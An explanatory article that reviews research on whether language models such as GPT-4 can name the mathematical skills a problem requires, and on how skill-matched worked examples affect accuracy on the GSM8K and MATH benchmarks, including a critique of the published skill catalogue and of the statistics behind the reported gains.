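# Language models that name the mathematical skills a problem requires

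## What is a skill, and what would it mean for a model to know its own?

A strong language model can usually name the skill that a mathematics problem requires. Researchers use these skill labels to sort problems and to choose solved examples for a model to imitate. They also cite the labels in debating whether language models know anything about their own thinking. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that models answer more problems correctly when they first see solved problems with the same label, and took this as evidence of such knowledge.

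Didolkar and colleagues give a simple example on a conference poster for the study. The problem is to find the speed of a car that travels 240 kilometres in 3 hours at a constant speed. They ask a model which skill the problem requires and why. The model outputs `speed_distance_time_calculations` and the explanation that the problem directly applies the formula relating speed, distance and time.

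The label is correct, but it is less clear what it shows. The model may have some grasp of how it will arrive at 80 kilometres per hour, or it may only have learned from the textbooks and lesson plans in its training text what people call such exercises. A teacher could write the same label on a pupil's worksheet without knowing how that pupil thinks.

### Prompts and worked examples

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers learned during training. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Didolkar and colleagues worked only through prompts, because OpenAI does not release the parameters of GPT-4,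 the model they used most.

In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved problems, called worked examples or "exemplars", before the new one. A prompt with eight of them is an "8-shot" prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so the examples influence the answer only as part of the text the model is continuing. Few-shot prompts commonly use the same examples for every problem, but Didolkar and colleagues give each new problem examples that have the same skill label as that problem.

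Three other techniques recur in the experiments, and one school problem can illustrate them. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting, and yesterday she worked for 50 minutes. How much did she earn?

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. The worked examples in the prompt show their intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own. For example, to calculate the pay for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, it writes that $12 an hour is $0.20 a minute, then multiplies by 50 to get $10. The steps help because the model computes each new word from the text so far, so it can use earlier results in later steps.

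In program-aided solving (Gao et al., 2023), the model writes code such as `print(12 / 60 * 50)` and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic. This prevents calculation errors but not mistakes in setting up the problem. A program that wrongly multiplies 12 by 50 still runs normally and prints 600.

A model that samples its words according to their probabilities will produce different solutions on different attempts. In majority voting, the researcher collects several of these solutions and keeps the most frequent final answer. If five attempts end in 10, 10, 600, 10 and 12, the researcher keeps 10. Papers write this as "maj@5" and often call the method self-consistency. It works well when the wrong answers differ from one another, and fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

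None of the three techniques specifies which worked examples go into the prompt, so Didolkar and colleagues could choose them by skill and keep the rest of each method largely unchanged.

### The two problem sets

Most of the experiments use two collections of problems, both from 2021. One is GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues, which contains about 7,500 school word problems for training and about 1,300 for testing. The problem about Weng's wages is typical. In a slightly longer one, a garden has ten yellow flowers, 80 per cent more purple ones, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple together, and the task is to find the total (35).

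MATH, by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 7,500 competition problems for training and 5,000 for testing. Its creators sorted them into seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, geometry, number theory, precalculus and probability. In one number theory problem, a whole number is "9-heavy" if it leaves a remainder greater than 5 when divided by 9, and the task is to find the smallest three-digit example. Since 100 leaves a remainder of 1, the first to leave a remainder of 6 is 105, which is the answer.

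Worked examples come from the training problems, and scores are calculated on the test problems. Accuracy is the percentage of test problems with a correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. A rise from 50 to 53 per cent is a gain of 3 percentage points, or 6 per cent of the earlier value, and it is not always clear which figure a paper reports.

GSM8K and MATH are now old, and leading models solve nearly all of their problems. GSM8K was already nearly solved when the skill-label experiments began. In the comparison by Didolkar and colleagues, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 93 per cent on GSM8K and 42.2 per cent on MATH with ordinary chain-of-thought examples. This left little room for improvement on GSM8K, so MATH is the more informative of the two, though its results still concern models of GPT-4's generation.

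### What counts as a skill

The same problem can be described as requiring different skills, depending on how it is solved. In another problem on the poster, two numbers have a sum of 45 and a difference of 3, and the task is to find the smaller one. The model labels this `solving_linear_equations`, but a pupil can solve it without equations by subtracting 3 from 45 and halving the result to get 21.

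Labels also vary widely in how many problems they fit. GPT-4 labelled a word problem about a printing press `multi_step_problem_solving`, which would fit most of GSM8K. Its label for a geometry problem, `understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation`, would fit hardly any other problem. In that problem, a triangle's area is numerically equal to its perimeter, and the task is to find the radius of the inscribed circle. Even the long label leaves out the fact needed to solve it, which is that the area of any triangle equals this radius times half the perimeter, so the radius must be 2. To reduce the number of narrow labels, Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 merge them into a shorter skill catalogue.

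Education researchers had faced the same question about human learners, and they turned to records of students' answers. Cen, Koedinger and Junker (2006), in *Learning Factors Analysis*, start from a table of the skills that each exercise needs and test how well it accounts for the records. For one student and one exercise, the model has the form

log [p / (1 − p)] = θ + Σₖ qₖ (βₖ + γₖTₖ)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the student's general proficiency, and qₖ is 1 if the exercise needs skill k and 0 otherwise. The term βₖ represents how easy the skill is, γₖ how quickly students learn it, and Tₖ how often this student has practised it. Splitting one skill into two is worthwhile if it improves the predictions enough to justify the added complexity.

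Lindsey, Khajah and Mozer (2014), in *Automatic discovery of cognitive skills to improve the prediction of student learning*, infer skills from student data. Their method assigns each exercise to one hidden skill, so that a student's expected accuracy rises with practice on exercises that share it. In three of the five tutoring systems they tested, the discovered skills predicted students' answers significantly better than skills specified by experts, and the experts' labels added little to the method. Skill names that sound sensible may therefore still be poor predictors of which students will answer which problems correctly. Mozer later co-wrote the study by Didolkar and colleagues.

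A second line of work concerned skills in language models. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe a graph that links pieces of text to the skills needed to understand them. As a model gets better at predicting text overall, its remaining failures have to spread more thinly over these links. From this, and from assumptions about how texts draw on skills, Arora and Goyal derive that the model should also improve on combinations of skills, including those its training text hardly covers. The theory assumes that skills exist but does not identify them.

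*Skill-Mix* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test. It draws k skills at random from a list the researchers supplied, adds a topic, and asks a model for a short text that displays all k. With N skills on the list, the number of combinations grows roughly as N to the power k, so when a model succeeds at larger values of k, most of the combinations are unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Arora and Goyal worked on *Skill-Mix* and then on the study by Didolkar and colleagues, which names both earlier works as an inspiration and has the model supply the list itself.

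### What it would mean to know one's own skills

Didolkar and colleagues call the model's catalogue of skills "metacognitive knowledge", a term from psychology. The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced "metacognition" in the 1970s. Georghiades's *From the general to the situated* (2004) traces the word to Flavell's earlier term "metamemory". The researcher Ann Brown called metacognition "a many-headed monster", and Georghiades documents a long disagreement over what it means.

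Flavell's 1976 definition of metacognition covers "one's knowledge concerning one's own cognitive processes" and anything related to them, including the properties of information that matter for learning it. For example, a person might notice that A is harder to learn than B, or think to double-check C before accepting it as fact. The definition also includes actively monitoring and regulating one's thinking. Schoenfeld quotes the passage in *Learning to think mathematically*, a 1992 review of research on mathematical problem solving, and calls it a "kitchen-sink definition". He notes that later researchers divided it into knowledge about one's thinking, procedures for regulating it, and beliefs and feelings that affect performance.

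Flavell's article of 1979, *Metacognition and Cognitive Monitoring*, is more orderly. It divides metacognitive knowledge by what the knowledge is about:

- persons, including oneself (that one learns better by listening than by reading, for instance);
- tasks (that the gist of a story is easier to recall than its exact wording);
- strategies (which methods are likely to achieve which goals).

Monitoring differs from all of this because it concerns a performance that is still under way. Flavell's article opens with children who studied some material until they judged themselves ready to recall it. The older children were usually right that they were ready, while the younger ones were usually wrong. *The future of metacognition research* emphasizes that *metacognition* in this sense includes a person's beliefs about an ongoing performance, which help determine what the person does next. *The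 impact of artificial intelligence on students’ metacognition* (Ji and Tan, 2026) likewise separates metacognitive knowledge from regulation, which includes planning before a task, monitoring during it and evaluation afterwards.

A model could have one of these abilities and lack the others. It would have knowledge about itself if it could correctly predict that it will fail at more geometry problems than algebra problems. It would have knowledge about strategies if it could tell when writing a program is more reliable than doing arithmetic in words. It would be monitoring its progress if it noticed halfway through a solution that an earlier step was wrong.

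A skill label fits most easily under knowledge about tasks. Didolkar and colleagues prompt a model for a skill "that would be required to solve the question", and the prompt does not mention the model that will solve it. They describe the catalogue, however, as containing the skills that the model applies while solving problems. The two descriptions match only if the model uses the skills it names. Knowledge about the problem alone might qualify as metacognition under Flavell's broad 1976 wording, which Didolkar and colleagues adopt. On a stricter reading, the label would have to reflect something about the model itself.

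Georghiades quotes Franz Weinert, who in 1987 listed three questions that the general definition leaves open: whether metacognitive knowledge must be used, whether it must be conscious and expressible in words, and whether it must transfer from one situation to another. Skill labels are expressed in words, but they don't show whether the knowledge is conscious. The experiments with worked examples provide evidence about use and transfer.

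They are much less relevant to monitoring. In one failure that Didolkar and colleagues describe, the problem asks for the number of diagonals of a convex hexagon and is labelled "counting and number theory". GPT-4 chose a suitable method, which is to count the diagonals from each corner, multiply by six and halve the result. But it counted four diagonals from each corner instead of three, so it answered 12 instead of 9.

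## How is a catalogue of skills built from a model's own labels?

Didolkar and colleagues build the skill catalogue from the training problems, before any test problem comes in. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 does the labelling, and the procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each training problem and writes one skill name for it, with a reason.
2. GPT-4 takes the list of names, merges similar ones into broader groups and names each group. The group names make up the skill catalogue.
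3. GPT-4 reads the training problems again and gives each one a single label from the catalogue.
4. The researchers file solved training problems under their labels. This is the example repository, from which they later draw worked examples.

### What the prompts contain

In step 1, GPT-4 receives one problem and an instruction to label it with a mathematical skill needed to solve it. The label must be in lower case and "very descriptive", with underscores between the words, so that it can serve as a key in a Python dictionary, a lookup table where each entry can be found only by its exact key. GPT-4 doesn't see its labels for other problems, so it may describe the same skill in different words each time.

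The model doesn't see the solution either, so the names from step 1 are partly guesses about how the solution will go. Seeing the solution would change many of them. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapted the procedure to compare language models skill by skill. They had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, name the skills for 2,470 mathematics and science problems, once from the question alone and once with a reference solution added. The overlap between the two sets of labels, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set, was 0.37, compared with 0.73 for two runs from the question alone.

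GPT-4's reason for choosing a skill can contain more information than the skill's name, but only the name goes on to step 2. For example, GPT-4 labelled the printing-press problem `multi_step_problem_solving`. The press prints 20 single-page spreads and 40 double-page ones, which makes 100 pages. It adds a page of advertisements for every four pages, which makes 125, and these fill 25 brochures of five pages each. GPT-4's reason goes through the pages, advertisements and brochures in order, but the name doesn't include any of these stages.

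The step 2 prompt contains the list of names and an instruction to reduce their number by grouping similar skills and giving each group a descriptive name. In the sample that Didolkar and colleagues print, GPT-4 turns 11 names into five groups. For instance, it puts `addition`, `subtraction` and `multiplication` into `basic_arithmetic_operations`, and leaves `order_of_operations` in a group by itself. The prompt sets no target number of groups. It includes no problems, so GPT-4 must judge which skills are similar from the wording of their names alone.

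Didolkar and colleagues do not print a separate prompt for step 3, but their prompt for labelling test problems serves a similar purpose. It contains the whole catalogue, a sample problem for each label, and the new problem. GPT-4 must choose one label from the catalogue and give a reason. Step 3 can correct some mistakes from step 1. For example, a problem given a vague name in step 1 can get a more specific label in step 3 if the catalogue contains one.

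### One problem from start to finish

The problem about the triangle whose area equals its perimeter shows what the merging changes. The formula that solves it has a short derivation. Lines from the centre of the inscribed circle to the three corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones. Each has one side of the original triangle as its base and the circle's radius r as its height, so for sides a, b and c:

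area = ½ra + ½rb + ½rc = r × (perimeter ÷ 2)

For example, a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 has an area and a perimeter of 30, so r is 2.

In step 3, GPT-4 replaced its first label, `understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation`, with `understanding_of_triangles`. The new label fits far more problems, but it leaves out the circle, even though the problem is to find the circle's radius.

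Other triangle problems may need different facts. In one that GPT-4 filed under `triangle_geometry_skills`, a triangle has sides AB = 16 and AC = 24, and the bisector of angle A divides it in two. The task is to find the ratio of the two areas, which is 16 to 24, or 2/3, because every point on the bisector is equally far from AB and AC. As a worked example for the inscribed-circle problem, it would show how to compare areas but not the formula needed to solve that problem.

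### How far the merging reduces the list

For GSM8K, the merging reduced about 500 names to 22. For MATH, it reduced about 5,000 to 117. Didolkar and colleagues also report the MATH counts by subject:

| Subject in MATH | Names after step 1 | Labels after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 823 | 14 |
| Algebra | 877 | 21 |
| Intermediate algebra | 805 | 23 |
| Geometry | 620 | 14 |
| Number theory | 492 | 15 |
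| Precalculus | 525 | 19 |
| Probability | 406 | 11 |

The seven figures in the last column total 117, but those in the middle column total 4,548, so "5,000" is a loose rounding. If some names occur in more than one subject, there are even fewer different names.

GPT-4 wrote about one skill name for every 15 training problems in GSM8K and two for every three problems in MATH. Didolkar and colleagues suggest this is because MATH is harder and more varied. They compare the excess names to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones.

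In practice, a narrow label has too few problems under it. The main experiments put eight worked examples in the prompt. If 5,000 names share 7,500 problems and each name has at least one, then at most 357 names can have eight or more. Over nine-tenths of the names would have too few problems to fill a prompt, even if a test problem matched one of them exactly. With 117 labels, the average is 64 problems per label.

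A label that is too broad causes the opposite difficulty. If every problem had the label `multi_step_problem_solving`, choosing examples by label would be the same as choosing at random. The catalogue divides MATH much more finely than its seven subjects do, which average about 1,070 training problems each. The 22 labels for GSM8K average about 340 problems each. When Didolkar and colleagues used GSM8K examples for other collections of word problems, they found the merged labels too coarse and went back to the names from step 1.

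Later versions of the procedure put more limits on the model. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), a method for producing training data, keeps the naming prompt almost unchanged, but its merging prompt calls for categories "narrow enough to provide meaningful insight" and a rationale for each one. Arda and colleagues set limits earlier, in the naming prompt, which forbids names such as "problem solving" and "mathematical reasoning" and any label that would apply to more than 15 per cent of a test.

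### Flaws in the published catalogue

The table of GSM8K skills lists 20 labels, although the text gives 22. Four pairs among the 20 differ only in word order, a plural or the word "and":

- `addition_and_multiplication` and `multiplication_and_addition`
- `addition_and_subtraction` and `addition_subtraction`
- `multiplication_and_subtraction` and `subtraction_multiplication`
- `percentage_calculation` and `percentage_calculations`

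This leaves at most 16 distinct skills, and perhaps 15, since `basic_arithmetic` and `arithmetic_operations` are also hard to tell apart. Step 2 was meant to merge near-duplicates, but GPT-4 missed some of the easiest ones.

Most of the remaining GSM8K labels name arithmetic operations and leave out what the problem is about. Didolkar and colleagues print four examples from the GSM8K repository, labelled `proportional_reasoning`, `percentage_calculations`, `fraction_calculation` and `volume_calculation`. Only `percentage_calculations` is in the catalogue. The other three may be left over from step 1, and they are more informative than most of the labels that replaced them. In the volume problem, Nancy half-fills an aquarium measuring 4 by 6 by 3 feet, her cat spills half of the water, and she triples what is left, bringing it to 54 cubic feet. The closest label in the merged catalogue would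 be something like `multiplication_and_division`.

The MATH list is within one label of the stated 117, but it has overlaps too. Intermediate algebra has both `solving_inequalities` and `inequality_solving_and_understanding`. Five of the 11 probability labels are about combinations or combinatorics in general, including `combinatorics_knowledge` and `combinatorial_mathematics`. One repository problem is to count the sandwiches Alex can make with one of 10 meats and two of 9 cheeses (10 × 36 = 360). GPT-4 labelled it `combinatorics_knowledge`, but any of the other four would have fit equally well.

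The names also suggest that GPT-4 merged each subject's labels separately. In algebra, 19 of the 21 labels end in `_skills`, while none of the 15 in number theory do. Four labels, including `prime_number_theory` and `solving_equations`, appear under two subjects each. The list is therefore closer to seven short catalogues than to a single inventory of GPT-4's mathematical skills. The triangle problem's merged label, `understanding_of_triangles`, is not in the list, and the nearest geometry label is `triangle_geometry_skills`.

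Some problems have labels that do not describe them. One is to find tan(α − β) given tan α = 8 and tan β = 7. The subtraction formula for tangents gives (8 − 7) ÷ (1 + 8 × 7) = 1/57. GPT-4 filed this problem under `calculus`, though the solution involves no calculus and the precalculus list contains two labels for trigonometry. Another problem, under `pythagorean_skills`, is to find the distance from the right-angled corner of a triangle with sides 6, 8 and 10 to the midpoint of its longest side. The published solution uses the fact that this distance is half the longest side, which gives 5, and does not use Pythagoras's theorem.

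These flaws may harm the catalogue's value as a description more than they harm the choice of examples. A percentage problem gets percentage examples under either spelling, though from a smaller set. If GPT-4 gives a new tangent problem the same `calculus` label as the old one, the lookup will still find the old one. Retrieval depends more on GPT-4 applying labels consistently than on the labels being correct, so better accuracy with skill-matched examples would not show that the labels are correct.

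The catalogue's size is unclear from the published papers. The proceedings abstract for the study, which Didolkar and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, describes the same steps but gives no counts. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) reused the MATH catalogue to select training data for small models. They put its size at 128 labels, but the lists they print contain 111. Those lists no longer include several odd entries, such as `calculus_skills` under geometry, but they still include `calculus` under precalculus.

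In the original procedure, Didolkar and colleagues allowed one label per problem for simplicity, but acknowledged that many problems need several skills. He and colleagues relaxed this restriction and had GPT-4o-mini choose up to five labels from the list for the problem's subject. For a problem that asks for the last digit of 3¹ + 3³ + 3⁵ + … + 3²⁰⁰⁹, the model chose `exponentiation`, `modular_arithmetic` and `sequence_analysis`. All three are relevant. The last digits of the powers alternate between 3 and 7, and each pair sums to 10. There are 1,005 terms, so one 3 is left over and the answer is 3.

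### Merging by similarity of wording

Arda and colleagues used embedding similarity to group 13,276 skill names, because they doubted that a language model could group such a long list. The names came from 9,523 test items in mathematics, science, logic and other areas. A trained encoder turns each name into 768 numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each name starts as its own group. The program then repeatedly joins the two groups whose members are closest on average, and stops when 100 groups remain.

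This method can handle a long list, but it produces uneven groups. When Arda and colleagues used only the main skill for each item, 43 per cent of the groups had fewer than ten items and ten groups had none. Counting all the skills named for each item left no group empty, but 36 per cent still had fewer than ten items. The MATH catalogue averages 64 problems per label, but many of its labels could likewise have too few problems to fill a prompt.

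Group names can be misleading here too. One of the 451 items in the group "Quadratic Formula" is to find the values of x for which √(√(x² − 16) − 3) is real. This requires x² − 16 to be at least 9, so x must be at least 5 or at most −5, and finding these bounds doesn't require the quadratic formula.

Arda and colleagues compared three grouping methods and chose the one that best predicted which language models would answer which items correctly, even though its groups were the least clearly separated. The number of groups made little difference to the predictions. With 50 to 500 groups, the probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one stayed at about 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, very small groups would be a greater handicap for choosing worked examples.

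### Which models can do the labelling?

Didolkar and colleagues tried four models on the labelling and merging prompts. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, did not produce a sensible skill name for any problem. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, could name skills but merged them all into one group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, managed both tasks.

The labels differ in how much detail they give. One problem is to count the ways five Democrats and five Republicans can sit around a circular table if everyone sits between two members of the other party. Mixtral labelled it `combinatorics`, GPT-3.5 `counting_and_probability` and GPT-4 `circular_permutation_combinatorics`. The circular table affects the answer. If rotations count as the same arrangement, we can fix one Democrat's seat and arrange the other four Democrats and the five Republicans in 4! × 5! = 2,880 ways.

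GPT-4's labels were not always so apt. For another problem, about how many different positive integers are the difference of two numbers from 1 to 16, GPT-4 gave the label `counting_and_subtraction`, which describes little more than the wording of the question. Mixtral made a clearer mistake when it labelled a problem about the squares of an integer's digits `order_of_operations`.

Didolkar and colleagues then built one example repository with GPT-3.5 and another with GPT-4, and compared them by having GPT-4 solve MATH problems with each. GPT-4 scored 51.9 per cent with GPT-3.5's catalogue and 53.9 per cent with its own. On 5,000 test problems, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1 point, so the 2-point gap is not large but is unlikely to be pure chance. It comes mostly from number theory (46.3 against 51.1 per cent), algebra (69.4 against 73.1) and probability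 (55.1 against 58.0). The scores were equal in precalculus, and GPT-3.5's catalogue did slightly better in prealgebra.

Didolkar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is the better labelling model. The two repositories differ in their skill names, their groups and how the problems are filed, so the scores don't show which of these differences mattered. The scores also don't show that GPT-4 benefits from a catalogue because GPT-4 made it. GPT-4 is better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, so its labels might have helped any solving model more than GPT-3.5's did.

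## How much does it help to show examples that need the same skill?

With the example repository in place, Didolkar and colleagues solve each test problem in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the new problem and picks one label from the skill catalogue, with a reason.
2. The researchers draw a few solved training problems with that label at random.
3. GPT-4 reads these worked examples, then the new problem, and writes out a solution.

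The main experiments use eight worked examples per problem. GPT-4 does both the labelling and the solving, though the procedure also allows a different model for each. Step 2 picks the examples at random from the training problems with the right label.

On their poster, Didolkar and colleagues compare two prompts for a test problem, computing sin 210°. The ordinary prompt's fixed examples include one about a scale drawing of a park and another about a geometric sequence. The skill-matched prompt has sin 510°, tan(−3645°) and the tangent of an angle in a right-angled triangle. The sin 510° example is close to the test problem because both reduce to the sine of 30°. Subtracting 360° from 510° leaves 150°, which has the same sine as 30°, or ½. The sine of 210° is the negative of that, −½. GPT-4 solved the problem with skill-matched examples but not with topic-matched ones.

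In another case, the examples are less closely related to the answer. The task is to round the cube root of −25 up to a whole number. The root is about −2.92, so the answer is −2. With topic-matched examples, GPT-4 answered that −25 has no real cube root and that the expression is undefined. With skill-matched examples, it answered −2. Didolkar and colleagues print three of the skill-matched examples. All three involve roots and one defines the rounding-up symbol, but none includes the cube root of a negative number, the step GPT-4 had got wrong. The examples may have helped GPT-4 handle such roots correctly without explaining how they work. The difference could also be chance, because GPT-4 sampled its words at random in these experiments and might have answered differently on a second attempt.

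### Does GPT-4 choose from the whole catalogue?

For MATH, it is unclear whether GPT-4 picks from all 117 labels or only from those for the problem's human-assigned subject. Didolkar and colleagues write in their abstract that the model sees "the full list of skill labels". But GPT-4 seems to have merged each subject's labels separately, which suggests a separate list for each subject. The labelling prompt also includes a sample problem for every label, so the full list would put 117 sample problems in each prompt, while a single subject's list would need between 11 and 23.

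Later work by an overlapping group also suggests that each subject had a separate list. *AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) followed the same labelling method with GPT-4o-mini, and its prompt for number theory offers only that subject's 15 labels. This evidence is indirect because *AdaptMI* also changed other details, such as allowing up to five labels per problem. The original experiment probably used separate lists, but its paper doesn't confirm this.

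Whether GPT-4 uses one list of skills or a separate list for each subject affects how automatic the method is. With separate lists, someone has to sort each new problem into a subject before GPT-4 can label it. MATH is already sorted by subject, but a new collection of problems might not be. Separate lists would also allow a cleaner comparison between skill-matched and topic-matched examples. Every skill-matched example would also come from the right subject, so the gap between the two would measure only what the finer label adds.

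### Results on MATH

Didolkar and colleagues compare skill-matched examples with three alternatives. The standard chain-of-thought prompt has fixed examples and scored 42.2 per cent. Topic-matched examples come from the problem's subject. "Complex" examples are ones with long solutions, an idea from *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022), where they raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 points for GPT-3. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-4 solved:

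| Subject in MATH | Complex examples | Topic-matched | Skill-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 71.6 | 71.16 | 74.28 |
| Algebra | 70.8 | 67.90 | 73.12 |
| Intermediate algebra | 23.4 | 24.14 | 27.02 |
| Geometry | 36.5 | 39.45 | 41.75 |
| Number theory | 49.6 | 47.03 | 51.10 |
| Precalculus | 26.7 | 31.13 | 33.70 |
| Probability | 53.1 | 54.64 | 58.01 |
| All subjects | 50.30 | 50.31 | 53.88 |

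The paper's headline result is an improvement of "11.6%" over the standard prompt. This figure is in percentage points, since the score rose from 42.2 to 53.88. The relative improvement is about 28 per cent.

The 11.6-point gain measures how much better GPT-4 does when the whole skill-matching procedure replaces the standard prompt. But that replacement changes several things at once. The new examples vary from problem to problem and match the problem's subject as well as its narrower skill. Much of the gain is possible without skill labels. Examples chosen for their long solutions bring the score to 50.30 per cent, about 8 points above the standard prompt, and topic-matched examples do equally well.

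Skill-matched examples improved results by about 3.6 points over topic-matched examples. Both kinds come from the right subject, so this comparison tests whether the finer skill labels help. Skill matching did better in all seven subjects, with gains from 2.3 points in geometry to 5.2 in algebra. If the finer labels made no difference, each subject would be equally likely to go either way, and skill matching would do better in all seven only once in 128 times.

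The quality of the labels seems to matter as well. GPT-4 scored 51.9 per cent when it used the catalogue that GPT-3.5 had made, only 1.6 points above the topic-matched score. Didolkar and colleagues report no result for random examples on MATH, so the contribution of topic matching is unknown. Problems with the same label often look alike, so the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a shared skill from the effect of a close resemblance.

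### Results on GSM8K

On GSM8K the gains are much smaller:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 93.00 |
| Random | 92.87 |
| Skill-matched | 94.31 |
| Skill-matched, majority of five attempts | 95.38 |

Skill-matched examples led to about 17 more correct answers than fixed ones, out of 1,300 problems. Random examples did about as well as fixed ones, so varying the examples from problem to problem brings no benefit by itself. There is no majority-voting score for fixed or random examples, and some of the extra point probably came from voting alone.

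Didolkar and colleagues also compare skill-matched and random examples separately for 18 skills, and the skill-matched examples do better on 11. If both kinds of example worked equally well, skill-matched examples would still do better on 11 or more skills about a quarter of the time by chance.

Small gains on GSM8K are unsurprising, since there is little room for improvement. Its skill labels may also be less useful for choosing examples, because two word problems that both need multiplication and addition may have little else in common.

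### Results with code

Didolkar and colleagues also tested skill-matched examples with program-aided solving. *PAL* (2022), which introduced this method, compares chain-of-thought solutions to the same problems with small and large numbers. In 16 of 25 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the failures with large numbers came mainly from arithmetic. This gives a reason to expect the two techniques to work well together, since the Python interpreter does the arithmetic and well-chosen examples might help the model set up the problem.

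The repository contains solutions in words, not code, so Didolkar and colleagues put three skill-matched examples in the prompt, followed by one fixed example with a program. The matched examples show the mathematics, and the last one shows the answer format. The baseline prompt has four fixed examples, all with programs. On 500 problems from the MATH test set, GPT-4 scored 52.0 per cent with the baseline prompt and 59.32 per cent with the three matched examples and one program. With seven matched examples and one program, it scored 62.00 per cent.

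The scores for each subject are consistent with 260 correct answers for the baseline, 296 with three matched examples and 311 with seven. (The last two counts would give totals of 59.2 and 62.2 per cent, slightly different from the published ones.) Of the 36 additional correct answers with three matched examples, 12 come from the 56 precalculus problems, where the score rose from 23.2 to 44.64 per cent, and nine come from algebra.

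Didolkar and colleagues probably took the baseline from an earlier paper instead of running it again. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports 52.0 per cent for the same method with four examples, and its scores for each subject match theirs. It also reports 51.8 per cent for program-aided solving, which may explain why Didolkar and colleagues give the gain as 7.52 per cent in their text, though the scores in their table differ by 7.32 points. If the baseline does come from elsewhere, part of the gain could reflect a different version of GPT-4 or different settings.

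The experiment also doesn't test topic-matched or random examples. The two prompts differ both in whether the examples match the problem and in whether most solutions are in words or code. We therefore can't tell from the 7-point gain how much the skill labels contributed. It is more comparable to the 11.6-point gain on MATH than to the 3.6-point one.

### How much of this could be chance?

Each test set is a sample of the problems that someone could have written, and GPT-4's answers vary from run to run. Two equally good prompts will therefore rarely get exactly the same score. The standard error estimates how far the gap between two scores typically moves for these reasons. For two independent runs with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n problems each, it is

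standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For skill-matched and topic-matched examples on MATH, p₁ is 0.5388, p₂ is 0.5031 and n is 5,000. The standard error is then 0.01, or 1 point, and the gap of 3.57 points is about 3.6 times as large. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error in points | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: skill-matched and topic-matched | 3.57 | 1.00 | 3.6 |
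| GSM8K: skill-matched and fixed | 1.31 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K: skill-matched and random | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Code: three matched examples and baseline | 7.32 | 3.13 | 2.3 |
| Code: seven matched examples and baseline | 10.00 | 3.12 | 3.2 |

Researchers usually treat a gap of about two standard errors or more as unlikely to be chance, because two equally good prompts would produce one only about 5 per cent of the time. The MATH gain is 3.6 standard errors, which would arise by chance about once in 3,000 comparisons. The GSM8K gain over fixed examples is smaller than two standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The code gain falls between these two, and the difference between three and seven matched examples is less than one standard error.

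The formula treats the runs as independent, but both prompts faced the same problems. An easy problem is likely to be solved with either prompt and a hard one with neither, so such problems contribute nothing to the gap. A paired test uses only the problems where the two prompts led to different results. If b is the number that GPT-4 solved only with skill-matched examples, and c the number it solved only with the other kind, McNemar's test compares the difference with its expected variation:

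z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

On MATH, b − c is about 180. If the runs were independent, about 2,500 problems would have different results, and z would be 180 ÷ 50, or 3.6 as before. If only 1,000 did (590 gained and 410 lost, for example), z would be 5.7. On GSM8K, b − c is about 17, so z would be at least 2 if about 70 problems or fewer had different results. A paired test could therefore make the GSM8K result reasonably good evidence, but it would require each problem's result under each prompt, and Didolkar and colleagues publish only the totals.

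Neither calculation covers everything that could vary. GPT-4 built the MATH catalogue once, and another attempt would have produced somewhat different labels and groups. The totals also don't show how much the score for a fixed prompt depends on which examples it contains. Repeating the whole procedure several times, including the labelling, would show how much the catalogue and the choice of examples affect the results.

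### Which mistakes remain

Didolkar and colleagues also examined whether skill-matched examples reduce the kind of mistake they should. They expected fewer errors in the main skill a problem requires, since that is the skill the examples share. GPT-4 did the sorting. For each MATH solution, it received the problem, the solution and the correct answer, and judged whether the solution contained:

- a calculation error;
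- an error in the main skill;
- an error in a secondary skill.

A wrong solution can contain more than one type of error, and a correct solution counts as having none. Didolkar and colleagues calculated a success rate for each type, defined as the percentage of solutions without that error. Success rates were higher with skill-matched examples than with topic-matched ones for all three types. Didolkar and colleagues take the result for main skills as support for their hypothesis.

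However, the success rates would rise if GPT-4 solved more problems, even if the mix of mistakes stayed the same. Suppose that 60 per cent of wrong solutions contain a main-skill error, whichever examples GPT-4 sees. With topic-matched examples, 49.69 per cent of all solutions are wrong, so 29.8 per cent contain such an error. With skill-matched examples, 46.12 per cent are wrong, so 27.7 per cent contain one. The main-skill success rate rises by 2 points because GPT-4 solved more problems. A better test of the hypothesis would compare the proportion of wrong solutions that contain a main-skill error.

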